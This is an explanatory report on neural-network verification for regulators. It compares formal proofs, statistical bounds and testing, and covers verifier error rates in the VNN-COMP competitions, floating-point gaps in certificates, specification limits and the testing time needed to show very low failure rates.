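# What regulators should accept as a guarantee about a neural network

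## What a guarantee about a neural network says

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training program sets those numbers from data, and no programmer writes the rules for turning an input into an output. Some networks are small and meant for safety-critical equipment, such as the much-studied ACAS Xu family, which engineers designed to prevent collisions between unmanned aircraft and other aircraft. Others are enormous and generate chatbots' answers. Developers who want an authority to approve such a system need evidence that it will behave acceptably, and they offer mathematical proofs, statistical bounds and test results. People call all three "guarantees", although they support quite different conclusions.

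Strict mathematical guarantees about neural networks remain scarce. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* is a report on an annual contest between programs that try to prove properties of networks. In it, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write that deep-learning systems "largely lack formal guarantees on their behavior" and call such guarantees essential for certification in safety-critical uses.

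### What a neural network computes

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the speeds and positions of two aircraft, and passes it through a sequence of layers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula for one layer as z′ = σ(Wz + b). The layer multiplies the incoming numbers z by a table of weights W, adds constants b called biases, and applies a simple function σ to each result. σ is usually ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The results become the input of the next layer. In a network that classifies images, the last layer gives one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer.

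Without ReLU, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and one table could show the effect of each input. ReLU makes each unit either pass its number on or output zero, depending on the input, and every pattern of active and inactive units gives a different weighted sum. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many of these patterns can never occur, but working out which ones can is part of the difficulty.

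A network's weights can be completely public and still not show what the network will do. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, studies networks with a single hidden layer (one layer between input and output) in which each hidden unit reads at most three inputs. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no program can correctly answer every yes-or-no question about such networks in a running time that stays manageable as the networks grow. Adding a little random noise to the weights does not help, though it might have been expected to break up the contrived hard cases. This is a worst-case result, and plenty of particular networks are easy to verify.

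One might instead hope to understand a network's mechanism, as an engineer understands a gearbox. This was long the main research agenda of Anthropic's interpretability team, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has moved much of its effort to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar pivot by Google DeepMind's team away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". Both teams still study the insides of models, but nobody can currently give a regulator a full, readable account of how a large model works, so the remaining option is a guarantee about the model's behaviour.

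### The parts of a claim

"This network is guaranteed safe" is too vague to check. An assurance claim is a statement, offered with evidence, that a network has a stated property under stated conditions. The field's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines a claim as a true-false statement with limits on the property's value, the uncertainty, the duration and the conditions. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026), which deals with records of what AI agents did, says each claim should also carry a limitation stating what the claim does not establish. For a neural network, six parts of the claim cause most of the difficulty.

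The first is the artefact. The weights define a function on real numbers, but the deployed network computes with rounded numbers, in an order that depends on its hardware and software. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the deployed network is a different mathematical object. Retraining the network also produces a different artefact.

Researchers write the property as a specification, the precise requirement that they check the network against. The standard form is that if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. Local robustness fits this form. X is every input within a distance ε of one given photograph, and Y is every output with the same label that the network gives that photograph. This covers little, because the label could be wrong for every input in X and the claim doesn't apply to the next photograph.

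Many properties that matter have no specification. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that people use machine learning partly because they cannot program the function directly. For example, someone who could specify exactly which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian would have much less need for a network to detect pedestrians.

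The set X is the input domain, and the choice of X can by itself determine whether a guarantee holds. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of the function f(x) = x on inputs within 0.1 of 1, with the requirement that the output be at least 1. The requirement fails, since x = 0.99 is a counterexample, an input that violates it. Narrowing the domain to inputs from 1 to 1.1 makes the requirement hold without any change to the function.

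Then there is the question of all inputs or most. "Most" needs a way of counting, and Bensalem and colleagues count by use:

failure probability = Σₓ [1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0] × p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that input x occurs in operation. A network that fails only in fog has a low failure probability in Arizona and a higher one in Newfoundland, even though its weights are the same. A claim about all inputs in a domain does not require p(x).

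A guarantee based on sampling, unlike a proof, comes with a confidence level, which readers easily confuse with the failure rate. In the claim "at most 1% failures, with 95% confidence", the 1% limits how often the network fails, while the 95% describes the sampling method, which would produce a false bound at most one time in twenty if someone repeated it many times.

Finally, a guarantee depends on assumptions, such as that inputs in use resemble the sample or that the sensor never delivers a value outside the domain. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting of researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and others, warns that the assumptions behind statistical methods may not hold in practice, and that worst-case proofs also need assumptions about the environment. In the verification contest, one problem consists of a network, a condition on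 its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. The problem doesn't cover whether those conditions correspond to anything a passenger or patient would care about, so the applicant has to argue that separately.

### Sound, complete, exact, statistical, empirical

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification on an input domain. It returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A verifier is *sound* if it returns "holds" only when the network meets the specification. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it returns "holds" whenever the network meets the specification. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes soundness as ruling out missed violations and completeness as ruling out false alarms.

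Both words describe the verifier, not the network. A sound verifier can prove a trivial property of a terrible network.

Many sound verifiers give up completeness for speed. They compute a set of outputs somewhat larger than the true one. If the larger set meets the requirement, so does the network; if it does not, the result is what *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state. Other methods are complete but not sound, and these are more dangerous to a careless reader. Szász and colleagues observe that a search for counterexamples that returns "true" when it finds none counts as complete, because there are none to find when the property holds. It is not sound, because it can miss counterexamples that do exist. Completeness without soundness provides no assurance, since even a program that prints "holds" for every network is complete.

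Authors also define "complete" differently. Liu and colleagues use the sense above in their introduction, but later they require that the verifier never return "unknown" and that it report "violated" only for real violations. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. *Sciduction* (2012), a paper on verification and synthesis more generally, calls a verifier complete if it outputs "no" when the property fails. A program that always outputs "no" meets that definition, read literally, and is also sound. These differences matter little among specialists, who mostly mean a sound verifier that always reaches the right answer eventually. For anyone else, the practical concern is that a complete verifier may run out of time before it reaches an answer, which leaves the question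 as open as an incomplete verifier would.

*Exact* describes an analysis that computes the true set of outputs or the true worst case, with no over-estimate. Some papers use the word differently. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) uses "exact" to mean "sound and complete", and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses it to mean "complete". The terms are worth keeping separate because an exact worst case shows the margin by which a requirement holds, which a correct answer of "holds" does not.

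A *statistical guarantee* is a bound on how often a network fails, inferred from a random sample and holding with a stated confidence. Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot deliver provable guarantees for real learning-based systems, and propose "provable statistical guarantees" as the achievable goal. The phrase is legitimate because a theorem supports the bound, but a hurried reader will see "provable" and miss "statistical". *Sciduction* similarly calls a verifier "probabilistically sound" when it is sound with high probability.

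*Empirical evidence* consists of results on the cases someone tried, with no proved or statistical bound on the rest. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also counts statistical bounds as guarantees and describes testing as less demanding "at the price of provable guarantees". The workshop report also says that testing and simulation give no formal guarantee, but calls them crucial for critical systems.

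### One requirement, five claims

A very small network makes the differences visible:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

The example network has one input, x, two hidden units with weights 1 and −1, and no biases. When x is positive, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs zero. When x is negative, the first outputs zero and the second outputs −x. The network's output, y, is therefore the absolute value of x. Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. We know in advance that the network meets this requirement, so we can use it to compare the claims.

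| Kind of claim | How a developer could word it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | A sound verifier answered "holds" for y ≤ 1.5 on every x from −1 to 1. | How close y comes to 1.5. |
| Sound and complete | A sound and complete verifier answered "holds" for the same requirement. | The same. |
| Exact | The largest value of y for x from −1 to 1 is 1. | Inputs outside the domain. |
| Statistical | With 95% confidence, y exceeds 1.5 on at most 1% of inputs drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. | Where the failures are, how bad they are, and any other way of drawing inputs. |
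| Empirical | y stayed at or below 1.5 on all 21 inputs tried: −1, −0.9, −0.8 and so on up to 1. | Every other input. |

The first two rows support the same conclusion because once a sound verifier has returned "holds", it makes no difference whether it is also complete. Completeness matters when the result is something else. An incomplete verifier may fail to prove a true requirement even on this network, whereas a sound and complete one will prove it given enough time.

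To see how much the last two rows differ from the others, suppose somebody adds a few more ReLU units, so that the output shoots up to 5 for some x between 0.501 and 0.502 and is unchanged everywhere else. The empirical claim is still true because none of the 21 inputs falls in that interval. The statistical claim is also still true because the interval covers 0.05% of the domain, well under 1%. The first three claims are now false, and no sound verifier would return "holds" for them. The spike may not matter if inputs arrive uniformly at random and a brief spike is harmless, but it matters a great deal if a sensor can stick at 0.5015 or an attacker can choose x.

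### The regulator's decision

Evidence comes in all these grades, but the regulator's decision is usually yes or no. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration authorizes medical devices. Both agencies can attach conditions to an approval, but they must still decide whether to approve the product.

Most of the evidence comes from the applicant, who also picks the specification, the input domain and the tests. Even an honest engineer who finds that a proof fails on a wide domain will naturally try a narrower one, as with f(x) = x above, and then report the success. Some answers are also harder for an outsider to check than others. The contest organisers generally do not know the true answers to their own problems. When two tools disagree, they side with the tool that answered "violated" only if it produces a valid counterexample,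 which they can check by running the network on that input. There is no comparably simple way to check an answer of "holds".

The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. Wrongly approving a collision-avoidance system can kill people, and wrongly refusing one also harms people, though nobody can identify them. The workshop report records the worry that over-estimating worst cases may produce systems so cautious that they are less safe.

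The contest's scoring has a simple version of this imbalance. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. A tool that is right with probability p therefore gains on average by answering only if 10p > 150(1 − p), which means p above about 94%. The same arithmetic applies to an approval. If wrongly approving a system causes a loss of C and wrongly refusing one causes a loss of B, approval is the better choice only when the probability that the system is acceptable exceeds C/(B + C). If C is a thousand times B, that threshold is 99.9%. The 95% in a statistical guarantee is not the probability that the system is acceptable, and 21 passed tests alone do not provide that probability.

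## Whether a proof holds for the network in use

A verifier can return "holds" for a network that later causes an accident. The verifier may have a bug, or may never have attempted a proof. It may have proved something true of a network that uses exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers. Even a correct proof about the deployed network may concern a property with little bearing on the accident people fear. Researchers have partial remedies for each of these problems, but every remedy has drawbacks.

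### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and an annual competition publicly records how often they go wrong. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ran seven tools on the 16 sets of problems in the main track. Some answers were incorrect or reported a violation without a working counterexample. SobolBox gave 55 such answers, NeuralSAT 5, CORA 2 and the other four tools none. NeuralSAT got 2,437 problems right and CORA 1,872, so their error rates were about one in 500 and one in 900.

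The true rates could be higher, because the organisers have no answer key and catch a false "holds" only when another tool produces a counterexample. If no tool finds one, the false result isn't penalised.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a counterexample. The organisers scored the same set of answers from the tools under two rules. Under the strict rule, a counterexample had to break the requirement when the organisers ran the network on it again. Under the looser rule, it could miss by up to one millionth.

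| Tool | Errors, strict rule | Errors, tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

All 382 of SobolBox's additional errors come from one set of 1,080 problems about classifying sentences. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, answered "holds" on 433 of these problems and "violated" on the other 647. Under the strict rule, SobolBox received credit for answering "holds" on 795. The two tools therefore gave opposite answers on at least 362 problems, and both received full points for them.

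SobolBox's high count seems to come from its method more than from bad programming. The tool runs the network on a well-spread sample of inputs, searches locally for more extreme outputs, and returns "holds" if the extremes it has found meet the requirement. Its developer describes that verdict as "high-confidence but unsound". In this report's terms, the verdict is empirical evidence, but it appears in the results as "holds", the same word used for a proof.

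NNV is harder to classify because it can produce either a proof or a statistical guarantee. Most of its methods compute a set that contains every possible output, which gives a proof. For larger networks it can also use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that calibrates its bounds on a sample, and the developers state that this method provides only probabilistic guarantees. On a set of 200 problems about classifying small photographs, NNV returned "holds" 190 times and never returned "violated". It ranked first under the strict rule, but under the looser rule 19 of those answers counted as errors and it ranked last with a negative score. Given the size of the networks, the errors probably came from the probabilistic method. An applicant could truthfully report that "an established verification tool returned 'holds'" whether the tool had found a proof, produced a statistical guarantee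 or searched for a violation and found none.

The true answers are known for two of the problem sets. For SAT ReLU, the designer generated 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, and translated each into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly. PyRAT, nnenum and NNV settled only 59, 44 and 18, but made no mistakes, as expected of a sound verifier. SobolBox got 10 right and 33 wrong.

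SoundnessBench is a harsher test. The α,β-CROWN team hid a counterexample in every problem where ordinary searches tend to miss it, so any answer of "holds" is false. NeuralSAT returned that answer 12 times and CORA 18 times. Both received points for it under the strict rule, because the organisers settled disputes by replaying counterexamples and did not consult the known answers. The headline counts of 5 and 2 therefore leave out 30 answers that the designers would call wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team had built the test. Kaulen and colleagues say they will explore scoring against known answers, which seems overdue.

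### Checking the checker

A bug matters more if somebody can exploit it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier (a program that issues robustness guarantees for individual outputs) by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson. It relies on a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the winning label's lead over a rival can shrink as the input moves. If the lead is m and the input moves by at most ε, the label cannot change as long as

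m > L × ε

If the lead is 3, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5, so the label cannot change. This conclusion depends on L not being too small.

The certifier's code could make L too small. It added a tiny constant at one step to avoid dividing by zero, which made networks with small weights look less sensitive than they were. For one network that reads handwritten digits, the certifier reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and robust to changes of size 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found label-changing images within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. A separate bug made the certifier approve, at any distance, outputs whose scores were all exactly tied, although the slightest change to such an output can change the label. Even without these bugs, the method was unsound because it estimated L by a procedure that approaches the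 true value from below.

Their remedy was to write a new certifier, rather than try to verify one of the large tools from the competition, and to prove its code correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Proving a program correct takes roughly ten times the effort of writing it, so they chose a method simple enough to keep the whole certifier small.

On the digit network, the verified program certified 95.74% of test images, almost the same as the unverified program's 95.76%. Computing L took 17 minutes for that network and 19 hours for one that classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. After that, each output took about 8 milliseconds. A bigger drawback is that the certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. The CIFAR-10 network that fits this description is right 57.7% of the time, about 30 percentage points below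 the most advanced networks trained for the same kind of robustness. For now, an applicant who wants a verified certifier may have to accept a less accurate network.

Another approach, proof certificates, leaves the large verifier as it is. An answer of "violated" already comes with a counterexample as evidence. For "holds", the verifier would have to record its reasoning, including how it divided the input domain into cases and why the requirement holds in each. A small program written by someone else could then check every step and whether the cases cover the whole domain. A verifier bug that today produces a false approval would then normally produce a proof that the checker rejects.

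Kaulen and colleagues describe mandatory proofs of this kind as a longer-term goal, and the 2026 rules of Ladner and colleagues still award points for "holds" without one. Developers would have to make every shortcut in their tools produce a checkable record, and the record grows with the number of cases, which can be very large on hard problems. The checker must also be correct, but a small program is much better suited to verification in Dafny than a large one.

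ACT, one of the tools in the 2026 contest, runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with the bounds that its own analysis computed. A result outside the bounds exposes a bug. The test is only partial, because results inside the bounds don't prove the analysis correct, but it takes little computation and would expose bugs in some tools.

### Ideal arithmetic and the deployed network

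Even a flawless verifier's proof may not hold for the deployed network, because most verifiers analyse an ideal network that doesn't round its numbers, while the deployed one does. Single precision uses 32 bits per number and keeps 24 significant binary digits, while double precision uses 64 bits and keeps 53. Worked from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision, which cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 (16,777,217) and rounds it to 2²⁴ (16,777,216). Double precision gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in single precision.

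A unit in a network may add up hundreds or thousands of products. Graphics processors split such sums into parts and compute the parts in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. The order can even change from one run to the next. The resulting differences in the sum are usually very small.

Differences in rounding can greatly change a network's accuracy. Szász and colleagues built digit-reading networks with a planted fault that only certain rounding behaviour would trigger. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another was sensitive to the order of addition. Its accuracy was 0.11% in five of eight combinations of library, processor and batch size, and 98.11% in the other three. With one library on a graphics processor, changing the batch size between one image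 and ten was enough to switch between the two results.

Szász and colleagues then ran verifiers on these networks in ten configurations, and none was sound for every deployment. All ten missed the fault that depended on precision and the hardest of the faults that depended on order. The verifiers compute bounds that contain the ideal result, or the result for one order of addition, but the deployed network's output can fall outside those bounds. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round its results.

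Jia and Rinard (2020) had earlier shown, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, that a proof can fail for the network in use even without a planted fault. They tested networks trained for robustness, using a complete verifier called MIPVerify and five methods that standard software uses to compute the same kind of layer. They adjusted the brightness of test images until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, and then searched nearby. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an image that the network classified differently, inside a region where MIPVerify had proved that no such image existed. One of the five methods, which is faster but makes larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

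This depended on the thin margin. CROWN, an incomplete verifier that over-estimates what the network might do, could not certify any of the borderline images, so it produced no false certificates for them. Jia and Rinard argue that adding a little slack, for instance by proving robustness up to 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, does not solve the problem, because nothing guarantees that the rounding error is smaller than the slack. They could also defeat CROWN with a network constructed for the purpose.

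*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested how much this matters for an ordinary network from an honest supplier, using the Dafny certifier that Murray had helped to develop. The certifier computes in exact fractions and has a proof of correctness, but the proof assumes that the network also computes without rounding. On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates at distances of about two millionths or less, which are too small to matter in practice. At the standard distances, a search around every certified test image found none.

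Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a million-fold. The digit network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those, he found a nearby image that the network classified differently. He found the same problem for 204 certified images (2.5%) with a network that classifies pictures of clothing, and for 370 (7.9%) with the CIFAR-10 network. The true counts may be higher, because the search can miss cases.

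For a normally trained network with comfortable margins, the arithmetic gap is probably small. It becomes serious when the weights come from a party with a reason to cheat, or when the claim holds by only a very small margin. Murray points out that a certifier that assumes ideal arithmetic cannot distinguish the two situations.

Rounding has also disturbed the competition, even though nobody was trying to cheat. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that broke the requirement on one machine and met it on another, so they scored the contest twice. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues standardised the software versions and replayed every counterexample in one reference environment. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly. If its output misses by no more than one ten-thousandth, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot be used against a tool that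 answered "holds". Two tools can therefore still give opposite answers and both earn full marks. The organisers call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that it does not define a valid counterexample independently of the implementation. A regulator rerunning an applicant's evidence on different equipment would face the same difficulty.

### What it costs to account for rounding

One response is to include rounding in the proof. Murray's certifier replaces the earlier condition with

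m > L × ε + E

where E limits how far rounding can move the lead, both at the given input and at every other input within ε. The extra term makes the condition harder to meet, so the certifier approves fewer images. In one mode it also runs the network in double precision before deployment and uses the measurements to shrink E. The table gives the share of test inputs certified for networks that run in single precision.

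| Network's task | Ideal arithmetic | With rounding | With rounding and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle-physics data (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

How much a network loses depends on how large its inputs are compared with the changes the certificate has to cover. The CIFAR-10 photographs are very large by that measure, so the result looks alarming. The size of the network is not the cause, since a network with the same architecture, trained to read handwritten characters, lost only 1.16 percentage points.

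In double precision, the certifier lost no certificates when it accounted for rounding. In half precision (16 bits), it issued no certificates for any network. This is a serious limitation because large models commonly run in 16-bit or smaller formats. Some chips multiply in 16 bits and add in 32, and Murray suggests that modelling this would help, but it has not yet been done.

The new certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found, and approved nothing on the altered networks at the standard distances. It took 19.5 seconds to do the CIFAR-10 computation that had taken the Dafny program 19 hours. It also accounts for the network's rounding, which the Dafny program ignores. But its code, unlike the Dafny program's, is unverified. Murray has machine-checked the mathematics but not the roughly 2,000 lines of Python, so there is currently no verified program that accounts for rounding.

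The loss is greater for other tools. ERAN, which Murray believes is the only other public verifier of this kind for networks of similar size, can analyse single-precision networks on a graphics processor. In that mode it proved robustness for 90.46% of the correctly classified digit images and 0.02% of the clothing images. Most of the leading competition tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, avoid this loss because they assume ideal arithmetic, which ignores rounding error.

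A developer can also restrict the deployed network to the arithmetic that the proof assumes. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value each unit can take, are sound if the network always adds in one known order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. The developer then has to keep the same chip, library and batch size, give up optimisations that reorder sums, and model every detail of this setup in the verifier. A routine software update could invalidate the proof. For example, Jia and Rinard note that switching to a faster method for computing image-processing layers would either void the guarantee or force a change in the analysis. They recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

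Fixed-point arithmetic removes the problem in a different way. Suppose every number passing between layers is a multiple of some step s, and every weight is a multiple of some step t. Then every exact product and sum of products is a multiple of s × t. If the accumulated rounding error is less than half of s × t, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple gives the exact answer, whatever the order of addition. For example, if both steps are 1 and the computed sum is 41.8, the exact sum must be 42.

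The developer has to use coarser numbers, which may reduce accuracy, and usually has to train the network with them in mind. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that there was much less research on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones. Szász and colleagues call fixed-point arithmetic promising but did not test it. Fixed-point or strictly ordered arithmetic seems better suited to a small network in an aircraft or a pacemaker, where engineers already control the hardware. A company serving a large chatbot on thousands of graphics processors seems much less likely to agree to either.

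### When the specification misses what matters

None of this helps if the proof covers the wrong property. The usual property for image networks is local robustness, which covers only small changes to an image. The CIFAR-10 certificates above cover changes of total size up to 0.141, where each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Raising every number by 0.00254 reaches that limit. Ordinary image files store brightness in 255 steps of about 0.0039, so making the whole picture one step brighter takes it outside the input domain. Fog changes an image far more than that, so a proof about the clear image does not apply to the foggy one.

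A new kind of object causes a different failure. A network with ten labels must give one of the ten for any image, even if none of them describes the object shown. A robustness proof may well succeed on such an image, but it then establishes only that the network's wrong answer is stable. This happens with familiar objects too. In ideal arithmetic, Murray's certifier approved 46.12% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but only 35.95% of the test images were both certified and correctly classified, so more than a fifth of the certificates were for a wrong label.

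The 2025 competition included several specifications meant to be closer to real conditions. MetaRoom covers a robot's camera that moves by about 0.01 millimetres or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. It specifies the range of values each pixel could take during the movement, and the tools settled nearly all of its 100 problems. Another set covers slanted digits. It attaches a second network, trained to produce slanted versions of an image, in front of the classifier, so that a proof covers every image the second network can produce within a certain range. The same approach could in principle cover fog, but the proof would apply to fog as the second network generates it, and someone would have to show separately that real fog looks like that.

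Specifications come closest to describing safety when the network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance family, has five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and three tools settled all 186 of its problems. The cersyve problem set goes further by requiring tools to determine whether a controlled system that starts in a safe state always stays in one, for every state in a bounded range and not just near sample points. But each problem includes a mathematical model of how the system moves, so the proof may not hold for a real vehicle that differs from the model, for example because its tyres are worn.

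Even in physical settings, people may choose a specification for reasons unrelated to safety. One set of problems tests networks that predict how to run an electrical grid. Its designers concede that their changes to the demand for power do not "exactly match physical laws". They also adjusted the size of those changes, and the size of the violation they would tolerate, based on whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. This is sensible for a contest, where problems should be neither too easy nor too hard, but an engineer responsible for a grid would start with what the equipment can withstand.

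Better notation for writing requirements helps a little. The 2026 competition introduced a format that can relate several networks, or several runs of one network, so a developer can directly require that a larger input never produces a smaller output. The old format had no trigonometric functions, so the grid designers had to build parts of their requirement into the network. Someone still has to know what to require, and people disagree about whether anyone can know this for general-purpose models.

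The difficulty arises quickly with language. In the set of sentence problems, one of the two networks decides whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, a question that a chatbot may have a legal duty to answer honestly. The designers took example questions, generated paraphrases with the same meaning, turned each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the paraphrases of each question. A proof shows that the network gives the right label everywhere in the box. But parts of the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a question worded in a way the designers did not think of may fall outside every box.

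## Statistical guarantees and how much testing they need

A statistical guarantee requires a tester who can recognise a crash or a lie, but not a complete specification of good driving or of an honest answer. The tester doesn't need access to the network's weights, and the method works as well for a chatbot as for a network with two hidden units. Its main weakness is that very low failure rates take an extremely long time to demonstrate.

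### The bound after a clean run of tests

Suppose that a network fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and that a tester draws n inputs independently from the same mix. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all of them pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

After a clean run, the tester can rule out every p that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so with 95% confidence

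p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. At 99% confidence it becomes 4.6.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed, 95% confidence | Clean tests needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion |

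Testers can still bound the failure rate when a few tests fail. One failure in n tests gives an upper bound of about 4.7/n at 95% confidence, and two failures give about 6.3/n, provided the tester fixed n in advance.

The small example network from earlier outputs the absolute value of x, for x between −1 and 1. If the requirement is that y never exceeds 0.99, the network fails whenever x is above 0.99 or below −0.99, which is exactly 1% of the domain. If a tester draws 300 inputs uniformly, the probability that all of them pass is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A tester who gets this result will report, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 0.994%, which is wrong because the true rate is slightly higher, at 1%. A network that failed on 2% of inputs would pass all 300 tests only 0.2% of the time.

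The 21 evenly spaced inputs from the earlier comparison would have exposed this fault because they include −1 and 1, while 21 random inputs would have missed it 81% of the time. An engineer who suspects trouble at the edges should test them, but those tests don't count toward the bound, which requires random inputs.

The same formula applies to a language model. A developer who draws 30,000 real prompts at random and finds no dangerous answers can claim a rate of at most one in 10,000. But somebody has to judge all 30,000 answers, and the judge is often another program. If the program misses a random 20% of dangerous answers, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), or one in 8,000. If it always misses one kind of dangerous answer, the tests give no bound for that kind. Even a rate of one in 10,000 may not be reassuring, since a chatbot that answers a billion prompts a day at that rate could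 give 100,000 dangerous answers daily.

### One failure in a billion hours

The arithmetic also works for hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a limit for civil airliners of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, although the formal requirement excludes software faults. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. The limit isn't excessive, because a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

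In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined whether a cleverer method could shorten the test. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester would expect to wait 10¹⁰ hours, over a million years, to see it fail once. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would still mean an expected wait of 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

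One possible shortcut is extrapolation. Programs usually become more reliable as programmers fix bugs, so a curve fitted to the early fixes might predict the final version's reliability. Butler and Finelli fitted such a curve to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. According to the curve, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but by then the remaining bugs would be so rare that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found a milder version of this problem in a real command and control system, where testing time grew faster than reliability. The total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130.

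They also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much harm it does. This risk seems worse for neural networks because retraining can change every weight, whereas a programmer may change only a few lines of code. A cautious assessor would therefore restart the count after each retraining.

Redundancy is another shortcut, but it helps less than it appears to when programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose three teams write programs for the same task, each program fails on one input in a million, and the majority answer wins. If the failures are independent, two or more programs fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs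 are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail.

A tester also can't confirm that programs fail independently at the failure rates that matter. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failures. A tester who then assumes independence will understate the joint failure rate more than 300-fold. Networks that learned from similar data seem especially likely to fail on the same inputs, so regulators shouldn't give much extra credit to a vote among three of them without evidence that they fail independently.

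Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. A flight controller doesn't benefit because it receives ten or more inputs a second in use. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

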